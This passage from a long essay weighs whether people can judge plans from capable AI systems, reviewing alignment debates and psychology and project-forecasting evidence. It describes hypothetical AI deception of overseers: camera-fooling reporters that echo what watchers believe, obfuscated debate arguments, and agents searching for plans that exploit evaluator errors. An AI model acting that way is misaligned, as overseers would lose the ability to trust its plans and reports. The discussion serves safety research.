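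The air conditioner example supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky's, which is that people can't foresee the result from the design alone. The inventor could still use a small pump to show them that a gas cools as it expands, or could switch the machine on. In mathematics, people routinely check proofs they could never have found, because the proof supplies the knowledge they lacked. Yudkowsky therefore also needs to claim that plans for acting in the world come with nothing as trustworthy as a proof. His reason is that an AI that understands its situation can choose its outputs, including its explanations, to deceive the people reading them.

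### Is checking easier than producing?

Christiano answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately disempowering humanity. But he thinks Yudkowsky is far too confident that people cannot check what such systems propose, because in research and development checking is nearly always much easier than producing. Drawing on this and his other writing, his case is roughly:

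1. Evaluating a piece of work usually takes less effort than producing it.
2. To catch a planner that is proposing something it knows to be bad, a judge needs to know only what the planner knows, not everything that will happen.
3. The judge can have help from AI systems about as capable as the planner.

If all three hold, people can reject plans that the planner knows they would not want.

To support the claim about effort, Christiano points out that people find it easier to review papers than to write them, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the work that went into it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. But a visitor is checking a finished website rather than predicting whether a plan will succeed,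 and may miss faults that aren't visible, such as a security hole.

Jan Leike's work on reward modelling relies on the same assumption. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he explains how an AI assistant could help people find hidden faults. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large body of code, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily decide whether it is one.

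This makes it easier to confirm that a plan has a flaw, but not to confirm that it has none. If a plan has ten flaws and the assistant finds each with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. If the assistant learned from the same data as the planner, it may tend to miss the same flaws as the planner, and then running the assistant again won't help much.

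John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people believe checking a solution is easier than producing one because they have seen a biased sample of problems. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, so checking is easy for these problems by definition. Outside NP, checking can be much harder than producing. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will. Judging plans is probably outside NP too. Littman and colleagues proved that exact plan evaluation is PP-complete. It follows that if every plan with a good enough chance of success had a short proof of this that a computer could check quickly, PP would equal NP, which few computer scientists believe.

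Christiano replied that a judge can refuse work that is hard to check. For example, if someone asks for a program that stops and can't follow the one they get, they can ask for a simpler one. If they ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that barely qualifies, they can ask for a taller pile.

A judge's ability to check a claim can depend heavily on what the producer hands over. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes, but nobody knows a practical way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the judge insists on seeing the two primes, a computer can confirm it almost at once.

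Wentworth objected that asking again does not help against a producer that looks for work the judge will wrongly accept. He argued that reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that hardly anyone would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That standard is reasonable for a developer who can discover bad plans in training and correct the system, but it is too low for a single irreversible plan.

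Both of them could be right about different judges. A judge who knows they can't follow a plan rejects it and at worst loses a good one, but a judge who wrongly believes they have understood it can approve a bad one. Christiano's strategy therefore depends on people being calibrated enough to recognise when they don't understand a plan.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends his argument to ordinary purchases. He expects that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, he would find faults he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He thinks people who delegate research to AI will have the same problem, because they don't know what to pay attention to.

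A commenter objected that Wentworth's refrigerator example shows only that checking is hard. To show that checking is no easier than producing, Wentworth would have to argue that people could more easily build a better refrigerator than notice what is wrong with the one they bought. This is a good answer to the general claim that checking is no easier than producing, but it doesn't show that someone approving a plan can check it well. If a plan would take 500 hours to write and 50 hours to evaluate, checking is ten times easier, but a judge who has only one hour will still do it badly.

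Wentworth also describes a company in which 100 workers each make one part of a product, which fails if any part is wrong. The product launches once and fails. The worker who made one connector cannot tell, even afterwards, whether they made it correctly. So knowing the outcome does not by itself solve the credit assignment problem.

### Can a supervising AI keep up with a planning AI?

In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, Christiano described a simple way to train a planner with AI assistance. Developers sample some of the planner's decisions at random, and people rate them with the help of a supervising AI. If the ratings are reliably low for actions that the planner knows people would dislike on reflection, training favours a planner that tries to do good things.

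Alfour raised the problem that a planner may come to plan further ahead than people can judge. Suppose the supervisor and its human partners can judge plans that reach one day ahead, and the planner learns to avoid bad plans of that length. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a bad plan of that length. The supervisor and its partners approve it because they see nothing wrong.

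Christiano asked how the planner could have learned to plan years ahead without ever carrying out a plan of that length. It might have reasoned from general principles, or found that a method for planning ten steps also works for a thousand. Whatever the mechanism, he saw no reason why the supervisor could not benefit from it too. In his version, the planner and the supervisor are parts of the same neural network and learn from the same data and experiments. The planner is trained to propose plans that people rate highly, and the supervisor is trained to answer questions about what will happen. If somebody asks how turning on a machine will affect a room's temperature, the supervisor might answer that there is a 30 per cent chance it will fall and a 70 per cent chance it will stay the same.

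For Christiano, the supervisor's answers need only be as accurate as the beliefs the planner implicitly acts on. He also defines a good evaluation narrowly, so that a clever plan for disempowering humanity must receive a low rating. A judge could meet this standard and still be poor at predicting whether an honest plan will work.

Alfour did not identify a mechanism that would improve only the planner, so Christiano's challenge still holds for raw ability. But the two parts of the network can receive different training signals. If developers reward the planner for real results, it can learn from facts that nobody understands, whereas the supervisor scores well only when people judge its answers accurate. Christiano said he usually pictured people rating actions before seeing the results, and did not expect this choice to affect the discussion. He did say that his work focuses on cases where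 the planner understands something that the supervisor fails to use.

Alfour's remaining worry was that the planner would eventually do much of its thinking outside the network, in notes, tools or other AI systems, so its implicit beliefs would explain less and less of what happened. Christiano agreed that a network with just a pencil and paper could, in principle, disempower everyone without representing that fact internally. He doubted that this made the problem harder in the near term, because training a planner to avoid bad consequences should also cover the consequences of building or joining a larger system.

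### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a case in which the planner has information that the judge cannot see. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to operate. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show after each sequence of actions it considers. People watch the predicted videos and choose a sequence whose video shows the diamond still in place.

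Some sequences of actions keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted videos look the same in both cases, and both predictions are accurate. A hindsight rating based on the camera would be as wrong as the foresight rating, because the real camera will show the same picture. MIRI similarly argues that nobody knows a rule that picks out only the webcam images that come from safe worlds.

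To predict the video correctly, the AI probably has to represent what happened to the diamond. The natural solution is to train a second part of the AI, the reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where developers know the answer. But two different reporters would do equally well in training. One reports what the AI represents about the diamond, and the other works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and in those cases people can't supply the correct answer.

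The vault example shows that a supervisor with all of the planner's knowledge might still repeat the judge's mistakes. Training might not produce such a supervisor, however, because reporting the AI's own belief may be simpler than simulating a person. Christiano and his co-authors looked for a training method that would work even in the worst case and did not find one.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

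Another way to use AI assistance is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. If one side defends a bad plan, the other is meant to point out a flaw small enough for the judge to check. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the "obfuscated arguments problem", which they had met in tests where people debated each other. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but cannot say which step is wrong.

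A debate about prime numbers could go wrong in this way. A fast test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime because nothing up to its square root divides it, and splits this into two claims, one for each half of the range. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater has to guess which. After about 1,000 further splits, the debate has come down to a single number, which almost certainly doesn't divide the original. The judge checks this and declares the dishonest debater the winner. In this example the honest debater could show the judge the fast test instead, but someone who doubts a long plan may have no comparable test to show.

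Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have since proved that some forms of debate can avoid the problem. Their proof, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), applies to questions that a step-by-step procedure of manageable length could settle, if a person could judge each step. The honest debater can run the procedure, find the first step where the opponent departs from it, and ask the judge to check only that step. This works even if the opponent has far more computing power. The proof does not cover conclusions that an AI system reached through intuition and cannot turn into such a procedure.

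*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, relaxes this requirement. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims and argues that its probability is too high or too low. If an obfuscated argument has 100 steps, the estimator can give each step a probability of 0.99 without knowing where the error is. If the steps are independent, the conclusion has a probability of only 0.37. To win, the prover has to show that some probability is clearly wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the error is either.

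The proof assumes that a true claim has an argument that survives small errors in these probabilities. Claims about long plans may not meet this assumption. If each of 100 steps has a 0.999 probability of success instead of 0.99, the chance that they all work rises from 0.37 to 0.90. So the theory is least reassuring about plans in which many steps must all succeed and nobody can recover from a failure.

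### Planners that look for the judge's mistakes

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects to making an agent care about ratings at all. He and Garrett Baker set out the argument in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), an essay on Turner's website, TurnTrout:

1. The agent's only aim is to find the plan that its evaluator would rate highest.
2. The evaluator overrates some plans.
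3. Among all the plans available, some earn a higher rating by exploiting these errors than any honest plan could.
4. A sufficiently capable agent will find one of them.

The agent then carries out a plan that fools the evaluator, and it has no reason not to. Turner thinks this would happen with any goal, even planting flowers, because the agent cares about the evaluator's opinion of the flowers rather than the flowers themselves.

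The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten actions to choose from at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 plans. If only one plan in a billion would fool the evaluator, that is still 100 billion plans. The highest-rated plan is not necessarily one of these, because the number of good plans grows too. But nobody could test an evaluator on more than a tiny fraction of the plans that a strong agent might consider.

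Turner compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares only about doing what his mother would rate as hard work. They behave alike until the second child notices that his mother, who has a crush on the gym teacher, unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher. He then studies less and spends more time in the gym. If the second child became vastly more intelligent, he might discover that some strange pattern of scribbles makes her give him a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

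He also rejects the idea that checking will keep the agent honest because checking a plan is easier than producing one. He does not expect that to be true when the agent knows how the evaluator works and designs its plans to defeat it. The optimizer's curse then becomes much worse, because the agent is looking for large errors in the evaluation rather than running into some by chance.

In a second essay on TurnTrout, Turner explains that this objection concerns agents that want high ratings, and that a developer can use ratings in training without creating such an agent. The objection also does not apply to somebody who thinks of a few plans, rates them and picks the best. Turner does apply it to approval-directed agents like Christiano's Arthur. He expects little trouble if Arthur chooses between a few simple actions, but if each action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart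 agent to find text that exploits its overseer. He is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent as intelligent as itself, and about 90 per cent confident that this holds even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the agent. He offers no measurements to support these figures.

Rohin Shah, who also works on alignment, replied that Turner had considered the failures of only one of the two approaches. Turner wants developers to give the agent good values directly, as with the child who cares about working hard. Shah asked how they would know they had succeeded. The child might instead come to value difficult challenges, sign up for harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Similarly, a developer who wants an agent to make diamonds might accidentally reward it for a picture of a diamond, or for thinking about pretty, transparent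 rocks, and end up with an agent that fills the world with quartz. Both approaches rely on people for information about what is good, and a capable agent can magnify a mistake in that information.

Shah also thinks the evaluator can make mistakes, as long as the agent cannot exploit any of them. This weakens Turner's argument considerably. An evaluator that makes mistakes only on plans its agent would never find is safe with that agent, although it may not be with a more capable one.

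Turner answered that values can be imperfect without causing disaster, because an agent that cares about diamonds does not look for ways to deceive itself about them. Shah doubted that values and evaluators differ so sharply in this respect. If the agent finds a more efficient process that leaves impurities in its diamonds, it has to decide how impure a diamond can be, and its search for efficiency will push it towards processes that exploit any errors in its own concept of a diamond. Shah claimed only that Turner had not shown evaluators to be worse, not that they are the better approach.

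### Which premises could be tested

The easiest claim to test is that people can recognise a flaw once someone has pointed it out. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. Software is a good place to start because someone can settle a dispute about a security hole by attacking the program. Christiano had looked at some results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and he thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once they were explained. Wentworth objected that people would rarely notice when they had been fooled. In software, however, a successful attack would reveal those cases too.

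Researchers can also test whether judging a plan is easier than writing one. They can plant flaws in plans, give judges different amounts of time and help, and compare how long the judges need with how long the plans took to write. In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth said his position is very testable but would take a lot of resources to test, because it makes weak predictions about many things rather than precise ones about a few.

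To test Alfour's worry, developers could train a planner and a supervisor on simulated tasks lasting up to a day, then test both on month-long tasks. The simulator would supply the true results, so developers could see whether the planner's plans improved faster than the supervisor's answers. To test Turner's argument, they could keep the evaluator fixed while the planner searches more and more plans, and record how often the chosen plan works. A falling success rate would support Turner, while a steady one would show that the evaluator is robust enough for that planner, which is all Shah asks for. A steady rate would not show whether the evaluator is robust enough for a stronger planner.

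Soares and Yudkowsky's claim about pivotal acts is much harder to test. Experiments can measure how well novices judge experts' plans, but no one can rehearse a plan that would change the world. Soares said he could not think of a pivotal act with safe analogues to practise on. Even if people found one, he expects that a system smart enough to carry out the plan could probably tell practice runs from the real thing.

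## Laboratory studies of how people judge multi-step plans

Psychologists can test how people judge a chain of simple events whose true probability is known. Yudkowsky and Kaufman disagreed about whether people can estimate an outcome well by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. The experiments instead show how people tend to judge the whole chain by intuition.

### Chains of events

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), had people choose between two gambles, one that depended on a single event and one that depended on a series of such events. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe her bets in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974):

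| Bet | How to win | True probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single draw | Draw a red marble from a bag that is half red | 0.50 |
| Chain | Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90 per cent red, putting the marble back each time | 0.48 |
| At least one | Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10 per cent red, putting the marble back each time | 0.52 |

Most people preferred the chain to the single draw, and the single draw to the bet on at least one red marble, so both times they chose the bet they were less likely to win.

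Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, which they called anchoring, is that people start from the chance of one draw and don't move far enough away from it. They saw the same effect when they gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in rising order. The correct answer is 40,320.

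They themselves applied the result to planning. Developing a new product usually requires a whole series of events to happen, so people who overestimate the chance of them all happening will be too optimistic about whether a plan will succeed or finish on time. A nuclear reactor or a human body can break down if any one essential part fails, so people will tend to underestimate the risk of failure. For the shop's 20-step payment plan, a judge who starts from the 0.95 chance per step and adjusts too little will estimate a chance of success well above the true 0.36.

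The same bias should make people too pessimistic about an agent that has several ways to succeed. Suppose an agent can try seven independent fixes for a bug, each with a 10 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 0.52, the same as in the third bet, which people tended to underrate. So whether people are too optimistic or too pessimistic about a plan may depend on whether it consists mostly of steps that must all succeed or mostly of alternatives where one success is enough.

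These bets show that people overestimated the chain's chance of success, but not by how much. Players would have chosen the chain over the single draw whether they gave it a 0.51 chance or a 0.85 chance, and the choice lowered their chance of winning by only two percentage points. The players also knew the chance of each draw. A person judging a real plan has to estimate the chance of each step too, and if they are too pessimistic about the steps, that can partly offset their overestimate of the whole chain.

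Detail can also make a chain of events look more likely than it is. Adding a condition to an event can never make it more probable. But Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, argue that people often judge probability by how typical a description seems. "The payment system fails because a certificate expires over a holiday weekend" may sound more believable than "the payment system fails", although it is less likely. But Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found in six studies that spelling out an event's details can make it seem less likely, because a detailed description is harder to take in. Detail could therefore make a long plan seem more or less credible.

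### Predicting when one's own work will be finished

The planning fallacy is people's belief that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested it on Canadian students. The averages below exclude tasks that the students had not finished when the researchers stopped checking.

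| Students and task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Average confidence of doing so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 students, honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% | not asked |
| 104 students, academic projects | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% | 74% |
| The same students, other projects | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% | 70% |
| 78 students, academic projects | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% | 84% |
| 41 students, one-hour computer assignment | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | not asked |

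The researchers also asked the thesis students when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible. Fewer than half finished by that date. Tversky and Kahneman had reported a similar problem when people estimated general quantities. People gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98 per cent of the time, but the true value fell outside them in about 30 per cent of cases.

The confidence figures come closest to a success probability, and they were badly calibrated. Students who said they were 84 per cent sure of finishing on time did so 44 per cent of the time. Confidence was also a poor guide to which students would finish on time. Among the 104 students, those who felt surer about an academic project were only somewhat more likely to finish it on time (a correlation of 0.29), and among the 78 students, confidence and finishing on time were not significantly related.

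The students' forecasts of dates were more informative than their confidence. Those who expected to take longer on their theses generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. These forecasts resembled those of Ben, the imaginary judge who ranks plans well but is too optimistic about all of them. The students' confidence was also too high, and it did little to distinguish plans that would succeed from plans that would not.

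Finishing late is a milder failure than not reaching the goal. Of the 62 students in the second study who had a deadline for their academic project, 81 per cent met it, though only 39 per cent finished by the time they had predicted. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people underestimate how long a plan will take, but much weaker evidence that they overestimate the chance that it will work at all.

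The researchers had the 78 students think aloud as they made their forecasts. In the 67 usable recordings, on average 71 per cent of a student's thoughts described how the work would proceed. For example, a student might say that they would start on Tuesday and finish whatever was left on Wednesday. Only 7 per cent of thoughts concerned similar work in the past, and 3 per cent concerned problems that might arise.

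Reminding people of their past did not help much by itself. In the computer assignment, a second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, but their predictions were still a day too early on average. A third group also described how they might finish the assignment at their usual time. They predicted 7.0 days on average, which was almost exactly right, and 60 per cent of them finished by the date they gave.

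But their individual predictions were no more accurate, with an average error of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students who had no reminder, because some were now too pessimistic. The exercise removed the bias without helping anyone predict which students would be late. Similarly, a developer who lowered all of a judge's forecasts by a fixed amount would improve their calibration without making them better at distinguishing plans that will succeed from plans that will fail.

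### Judging somebody else's plan

A user who reads an AI agent's plan did not write it, so the comparison between planners and observers is more relevant. In their last study, Buehler and colleagues recruited 123 more students as observers. Each observer read about one of the 41 students who had done the computer assignment without a reminder, and predicted when that student would finish. All the observers saw the deadline and the student's own prediction. Some also saw the student's plans, the student's account of when they usually finished such work, or both.

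| | Average forecast | Actual average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students doing the assignment | 5.5 days | 6.8 days |
| Observers, all groups | 8.5 days | 6.8 days |
| Observers who saw only the plans | 8.0 days | 6.8 days |
| Observers who saw only the past record | 8.8 days | 6.8 days |

The observers were too pessimistic, and they thought much more about what could go wrong than the students who had written the plans. Of the observers who saw only the plans, 59 per cent mentioned possible problems, compared with 10 per cent of the students. Reading a plan did not make observers as optimistic as the student who wrote it, although the group that saw only plans was slightly more hopeful than the other observers.

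The observers' forecasts were more cautious than the students' own, but no more accurate. They were wrong by 2.7 days on average, compared with 1.8 for the students, a difference that was not statistically significant. The observers were also no better at telling who would finish early, even though they could see and use each student's prediction.

The observers were wrong partly because they relied on the students' past record. The students said they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but they finished this assignment earlier. Buehler and colleagues expect observers to make the opposite error when a task takes longer than the planner's past tasks did. An outsider's advantage therefore depends on having a record of similar tasks. A user of a new AI model may have no such record, or only one for an older model.

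Users may be less sceptical than these observers for other reasons too. The observers gained nothing if the student finished early, whereas a shop owner who has asked for a new payment system wants it to work. Observers also know from experience that students put work off, but they have no comparable sense of how a coding agent fails.

### Does listing the steps help?

If people are too optimistic because they overlook parts of a job, making them list the parts, which psychologists call unpacking, should help. Kruger and Evans tested this in 2004 by asking people how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed everybody they planned to buy for gave longer estimates overall than those who answered directly. Moher summarises their work as showing that unpacking a task into steps also reduces the planning fallacy.

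Mentioning a task's steps does not always lengthen estimates of how long it will take. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014), in *Unpacking estimates of task duration*, asked 152 Italian students how long they would need to format a dictionary entry. For one group, the question mentioned adding italics and boldface, which people consider quick. For another, it mentioned inserting special phonetic characters, which people consider slow. Students gave lower estimates when the question mentioned the quick operations than when it mentioned neither kind, and they gave the highest estimates when it mentioned the slow ones.

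The position of the step mentioned in a question also affects people's estimates. In a second experiment, 101 students estimated how long they would take to get ready for a date after going jogging. Those whose question mentioned taking off their running clothes gave longer estimates than those whose question mentioned putting on the clothes they had chosen. Both groups later listed about the same number of activities, but the second group allowed less time for each. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that mentioning a late step makes people treat the earlier steps as already past and imagine them less fully. Mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway had no effect.

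Unpacking a task into steps therefore lengthens time estimates when it reminds people of slow work they would have missed. Carney (2023) reports in a conference poster that unpacking raised estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance rather than missing knowledge. Longer estimates are not necessarily more accurate, and Hadjichristidis's experiments cannot show which estimates were closer because the students never did the tasks.

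An AI agent's plan is already a list of steps, but the agent chose which steps to include. The payment plan might have five steps for renaming files and one to "fix any failing tests", which could take longer than all the rest. If a list narrows readers' attention to what it contains, a user may underestimate the work. A list of risks can mislead in the same way. Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from disease, though the two are the same. Warning a user that the payment plan could fail because of a power cut, a flood or any other cause might likewise make failure seem less likely than a warning that names no causes.

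### How far people look ahead

People struggle to foresee every branch of a plan partly because they have time to examine only a small part of the tree of possible sequences before they must act. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes recordings of brain activity that suggest one kind of step-by-step simulation takes about 0.8 seconds per state. At that speed, a person could run through a single 20-step sequence in 16 seconds, but visiting every state in a 20-step tree with two options at each step would take about 19 days nonstop. The states in such experiments are also far simpler than a half-converted online shop.

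Researchers cannot watch people plan, so they mostly infer how people search through possible plans by fitting models to their choices. In one experiment, participants watched a pattern of disks of different sizes scroll down a touchscreen and traced a path through it, earning more for larger disks. Their choices fitted a model in which they planned several steps ahead. When the task became too demanding, they looked less far ahead or updated their plans less often, but their calculations did not become less precise.

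Another experiment tested whether people avoid thinking about unpleasant steps. Participants made a series of choices between two moves, each of which won or lost them points. The best sequence sometimes began with a large loss that led to bigger gains. Participants considered several sequences but tended to drop those that looked unpromising, a habit psychologists call pruning. In this task, pruning could make them miss the best sequence.

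People who stop searching early still need a way to judge what will follow. In one model that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, people search a few steps ahead and then judge the resulting situation by habit, based on past experience. The model also reproduces the gradual shift from deliberate planning to habit as people practise a task. This suggests one way expertise can help without a deeper search. An experienced programmer who looks five steps ahead can judge better than a novice whether the code at that point is in good shape. But this judgement depends on past experience, so an expert may think an unfamiliar design is wrong when it is fine.

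None of these experiments asked people to rate a plan that somebody else had found. Rating such a plan removes the part of planning that takes the most effort, because the judge follows one sequence of steps instead of searching a whole tree of them. This supports Christiano's view that checking something takes less effort than producing it. But the judge still has to look ahead to picture what happens if a step fails.

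If people judge the plans they are given in the same way that they make their own, they are likely to make two kinds of error. They may reject a good plan because it starts with a loss, such as taking the shop offline for a day to move its customer records safely. Christiano's Arthur, which plays only the chess moves that its overseer can appreciate, would never make such a sacrifice. They may also approve a plan that looks good at step 5 but goes wrong at step 14, because they stop looking ahead before the trouble starts and rely on their habitual sense of what a good position is. A planner that has searched further ahead than the judge will produce more plans of both kinds.

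### The Baba Is You exercise

An informal exercise came closer to the question than most of these experiments, because the participants wrote complete plans, put probabilities on them and then carried them out. The organiser of a planning workshop gave three young AI alignment researchers a level of *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players normally learn by moving around and trying things. The researchers were asked to study the level without moving, write down every step of a solution and give each step a probability, aiming to get it right first time.

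All three participants decided the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption about the game was true. Each gave the assumption about a 70 per cent chance of being true, carried out the plan and failed. They then found another assumption that the level seemed to need, and gave that about 70 per cent as well. After three attempts each, they had made nine such predictions, all of them wrong, and only one participant had gone down to 60 per cent. A well-calibrated judge would get all nine of these forecasts wrong only about once in 40,000 tries.

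This is anecdotal evidence from three people with no control group, and the organiser was immediately struck by how well the result matched Yudkowsky's complaint about people who adopt convenient assumptions. The nine predictions also exclude some successes, because the two participants new to the game had solved its first few easy levels by the same method. A later group that included more experienced people did better. One of them wrote a correct plan on the first attempt, and another failed but had predicted a suitably low chance of success.

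People who commented on the exercise raised several objections:

- Players know that a puzzle has a solution. If they have ruled out everything else, it is sensible to believe the one assumption that would make it solvable. Their mistake was to think they had searched more thoroughly than they had. Real problems come with no such guarantee.
- The designer of a puzzle makes the solution surprising on purpose. One commenter expected far more first plans to work in a game about building bridges. The same commenter thought a deliberately tricky puzzle was a fair comparison for security work, where an opponent looks for weaknesses.
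- Almost no complicated plan works the first time, so the better lesson may be to arrange for more attempts.
- If people reason badly about unfamiliar things, that is as much a reason to distrust predictions of disaster as to distrust plans for avoiding it.

A defender of the exercise replied to the last objection that the errors were all in the same direction, with participants repeatedly raising the probability of whatever their plan needed. That is a more specific fault than poor reasoning, and it would affect plans more than forecasts in general. One commenter proposed a better test, mixing solvable and unsolvable levels and letting players write either a solution or a proof that there is none. This would show whether people still favour the convenient assumption when they can't count on a solution.

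### From short tasks to long plans

Short tasks are good for finding the causes of errors in judgement. When people estimate the chance of drawing particular marbles from a bag, experimenters know the true probability and can change one thing at a time, so a wrong answer must come from the person's judgement and not from bad luck or missing facts. If people misjudge seven draws from a bag whose contents they know, there is little reason to expect them to judge 20 dependent steps in unfamiliar software accurately by intuition.

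These studies are much less useful for predicting how large the error will be. Even among the Canadian students, the average overrun ranged from 18 per cent to 84 per cent of the predicted time. It was 64 per cent for the thesis, which took longest, and higher for everyday projects that took a week or two. These figures don't support a rule that longer work brings proportionally larger errors, least of all for work that lasts years.

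People can also intervene during a long plan, which they can't do with a single bet. A manager can get advice, add staff or drop part of the work, and a user can stop an agent after step 6 and check its work. On the other hand, the students were forecasting ordinary work that they understood, and most had done something like it before. Someone approving a plan from a more capable planner may lack that understanding and experience.

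## Forecasts of real projects checked against their outcomes

Governments and companies usually write down a budget, a schedule and a list of expected benefits before they build a railway or replace a computer system, so anyone who measures the results can check those forecasts. Unlike laboratory studies, these records cover plans that took years and involved thousands of people, but they rarely show why a forecast was wrong.

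### Large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of project management, has spent decades collecting records of how projects turned out against their forecasts. *Why do large projects go over budget?* (strategy+business) puts his database at more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries. His co-author Dan Gardner told Mind Tools (2023) that just under half came in on budget, and about 8.5 per cent came in both on budget and on time. Flyvbjerg told Thought Economics that only 0.5 per cent met both targets and delivered the promised benefits. *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (Project Management Institute, 2026) also gives 0.5 per cent, for a larger set of projects.

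If planners had set each of the three targets so that a project had an even chance of meeting it, and those chances were independent, one project in eight would have met all three. Only one in 200 did, so the targets were too optimistic, unless meeting one usually meant missing another. But a project can miss a target and still be worth building. *Forecast errors and welfare conclusions based on the Flyvbjerg database* uses simulations to argue that even errors this large need not mean society lost out. It also notes that the database is not freely accessible, which makes the headline figures hard for outsiders to check.

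Transport projects have a worse record on cost than the database as a whole. Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) covers 258 of them in 20 countries. Nine in ten cost more than planned, and railways cost on average 44.7 per cent more, after inflation, than was estimated when the decision to build was made. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports both cost and traffic for 12 urban railways. On average, they cost 40.3 per cent more than forecast and carried 47.8 per cent less traffic. If benefits are proportional to traffic, a line with those errors that was forecast to deliver $2 of benefit for every dollar spent would deliver about 74 cents.

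Some forecasts were much better. Conversable Economist (2021) reports that Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester studied 2,062 public projects in 104 countries. According to the construction magazine ENR, they found that benefit forecasts for roads, bridges, buildings and power plants were fairly accurate, while the benefits of railways fell short of their forecasts by 34 per cent and those of rapid bus systems by 58 per cent. They warned that most of the samples with benefit data were small.

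### Reference-class forecasting

If similar projects keep overrunning by similar amounts, planners can use the record to correct the next estimate. Flyvbjerg promotes a method for this called reference-class forecasting:

1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the new one, such as urban railways.
2. Compare each project's final cost with its estimate at the decision to build, and rank the overruns from smallest to largest.
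3. Decide how much risk of an overrun is acceptable, and raise the new estimate to match.

Suppose half of the past railways overran by 40 per cent or less, and 80 per cent overran by 60 per cent or less. A city whose engineers estimate a new line at $1 billion can then set a budget without working out what will go wrong. It should set aside $1.4 billion for an even chance of staying within budget, or $1.6 billion for an 80 per cent chance.

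*Survival of the Unfittest* found that the average overrun had not changed in 70 years, which is a reason to expect this correction to work. Planners who had added the past average to each new estimate would have been about right overall. But this is a calculation from old records, which is weaker evidence than a trial in which some planners use the method and others don't. As with the students in the computer assignment, the correction improves calibration but not discrimination, because adding 40 per cent to ten railway estimates leaves their order unchanged.

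The choice of reference class also affects the forecast. Overruns differ significantly between types of transport project, so a planner who wants a low budget can argue that a new line resembles the types with smaller overruns.

### Honest error, strategy or selection

Researchers disagree about whether overruns come from honest optimism or from promoters who understate costs to win approval. Flyvbjerg has argued for both explanations at different times. His study with Bester blames optimism. In *Why Mass Media Matter to Planning Research* (2013), he says that even planners who merely gave in to political and economic pressure when they prepared misleading forecasts would have acted unethically, and sometimes unlawfully.

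Deception could explain why forecasts didn't improve in 70 years, because promoters have always had a reason to make their projects look cheap. Honest error could also explain it if planners seldom see how their forecasts turned out. The students who finished their theses late had no funder to persuade, so honest error can cause overruns on its own, but that doesn't show how much of a railway's overrun it explains. The cause matters because adding 40 per cent to a forecast corrects for honest error, but a dishonest planner who knows about the correction can start with a lower figure.

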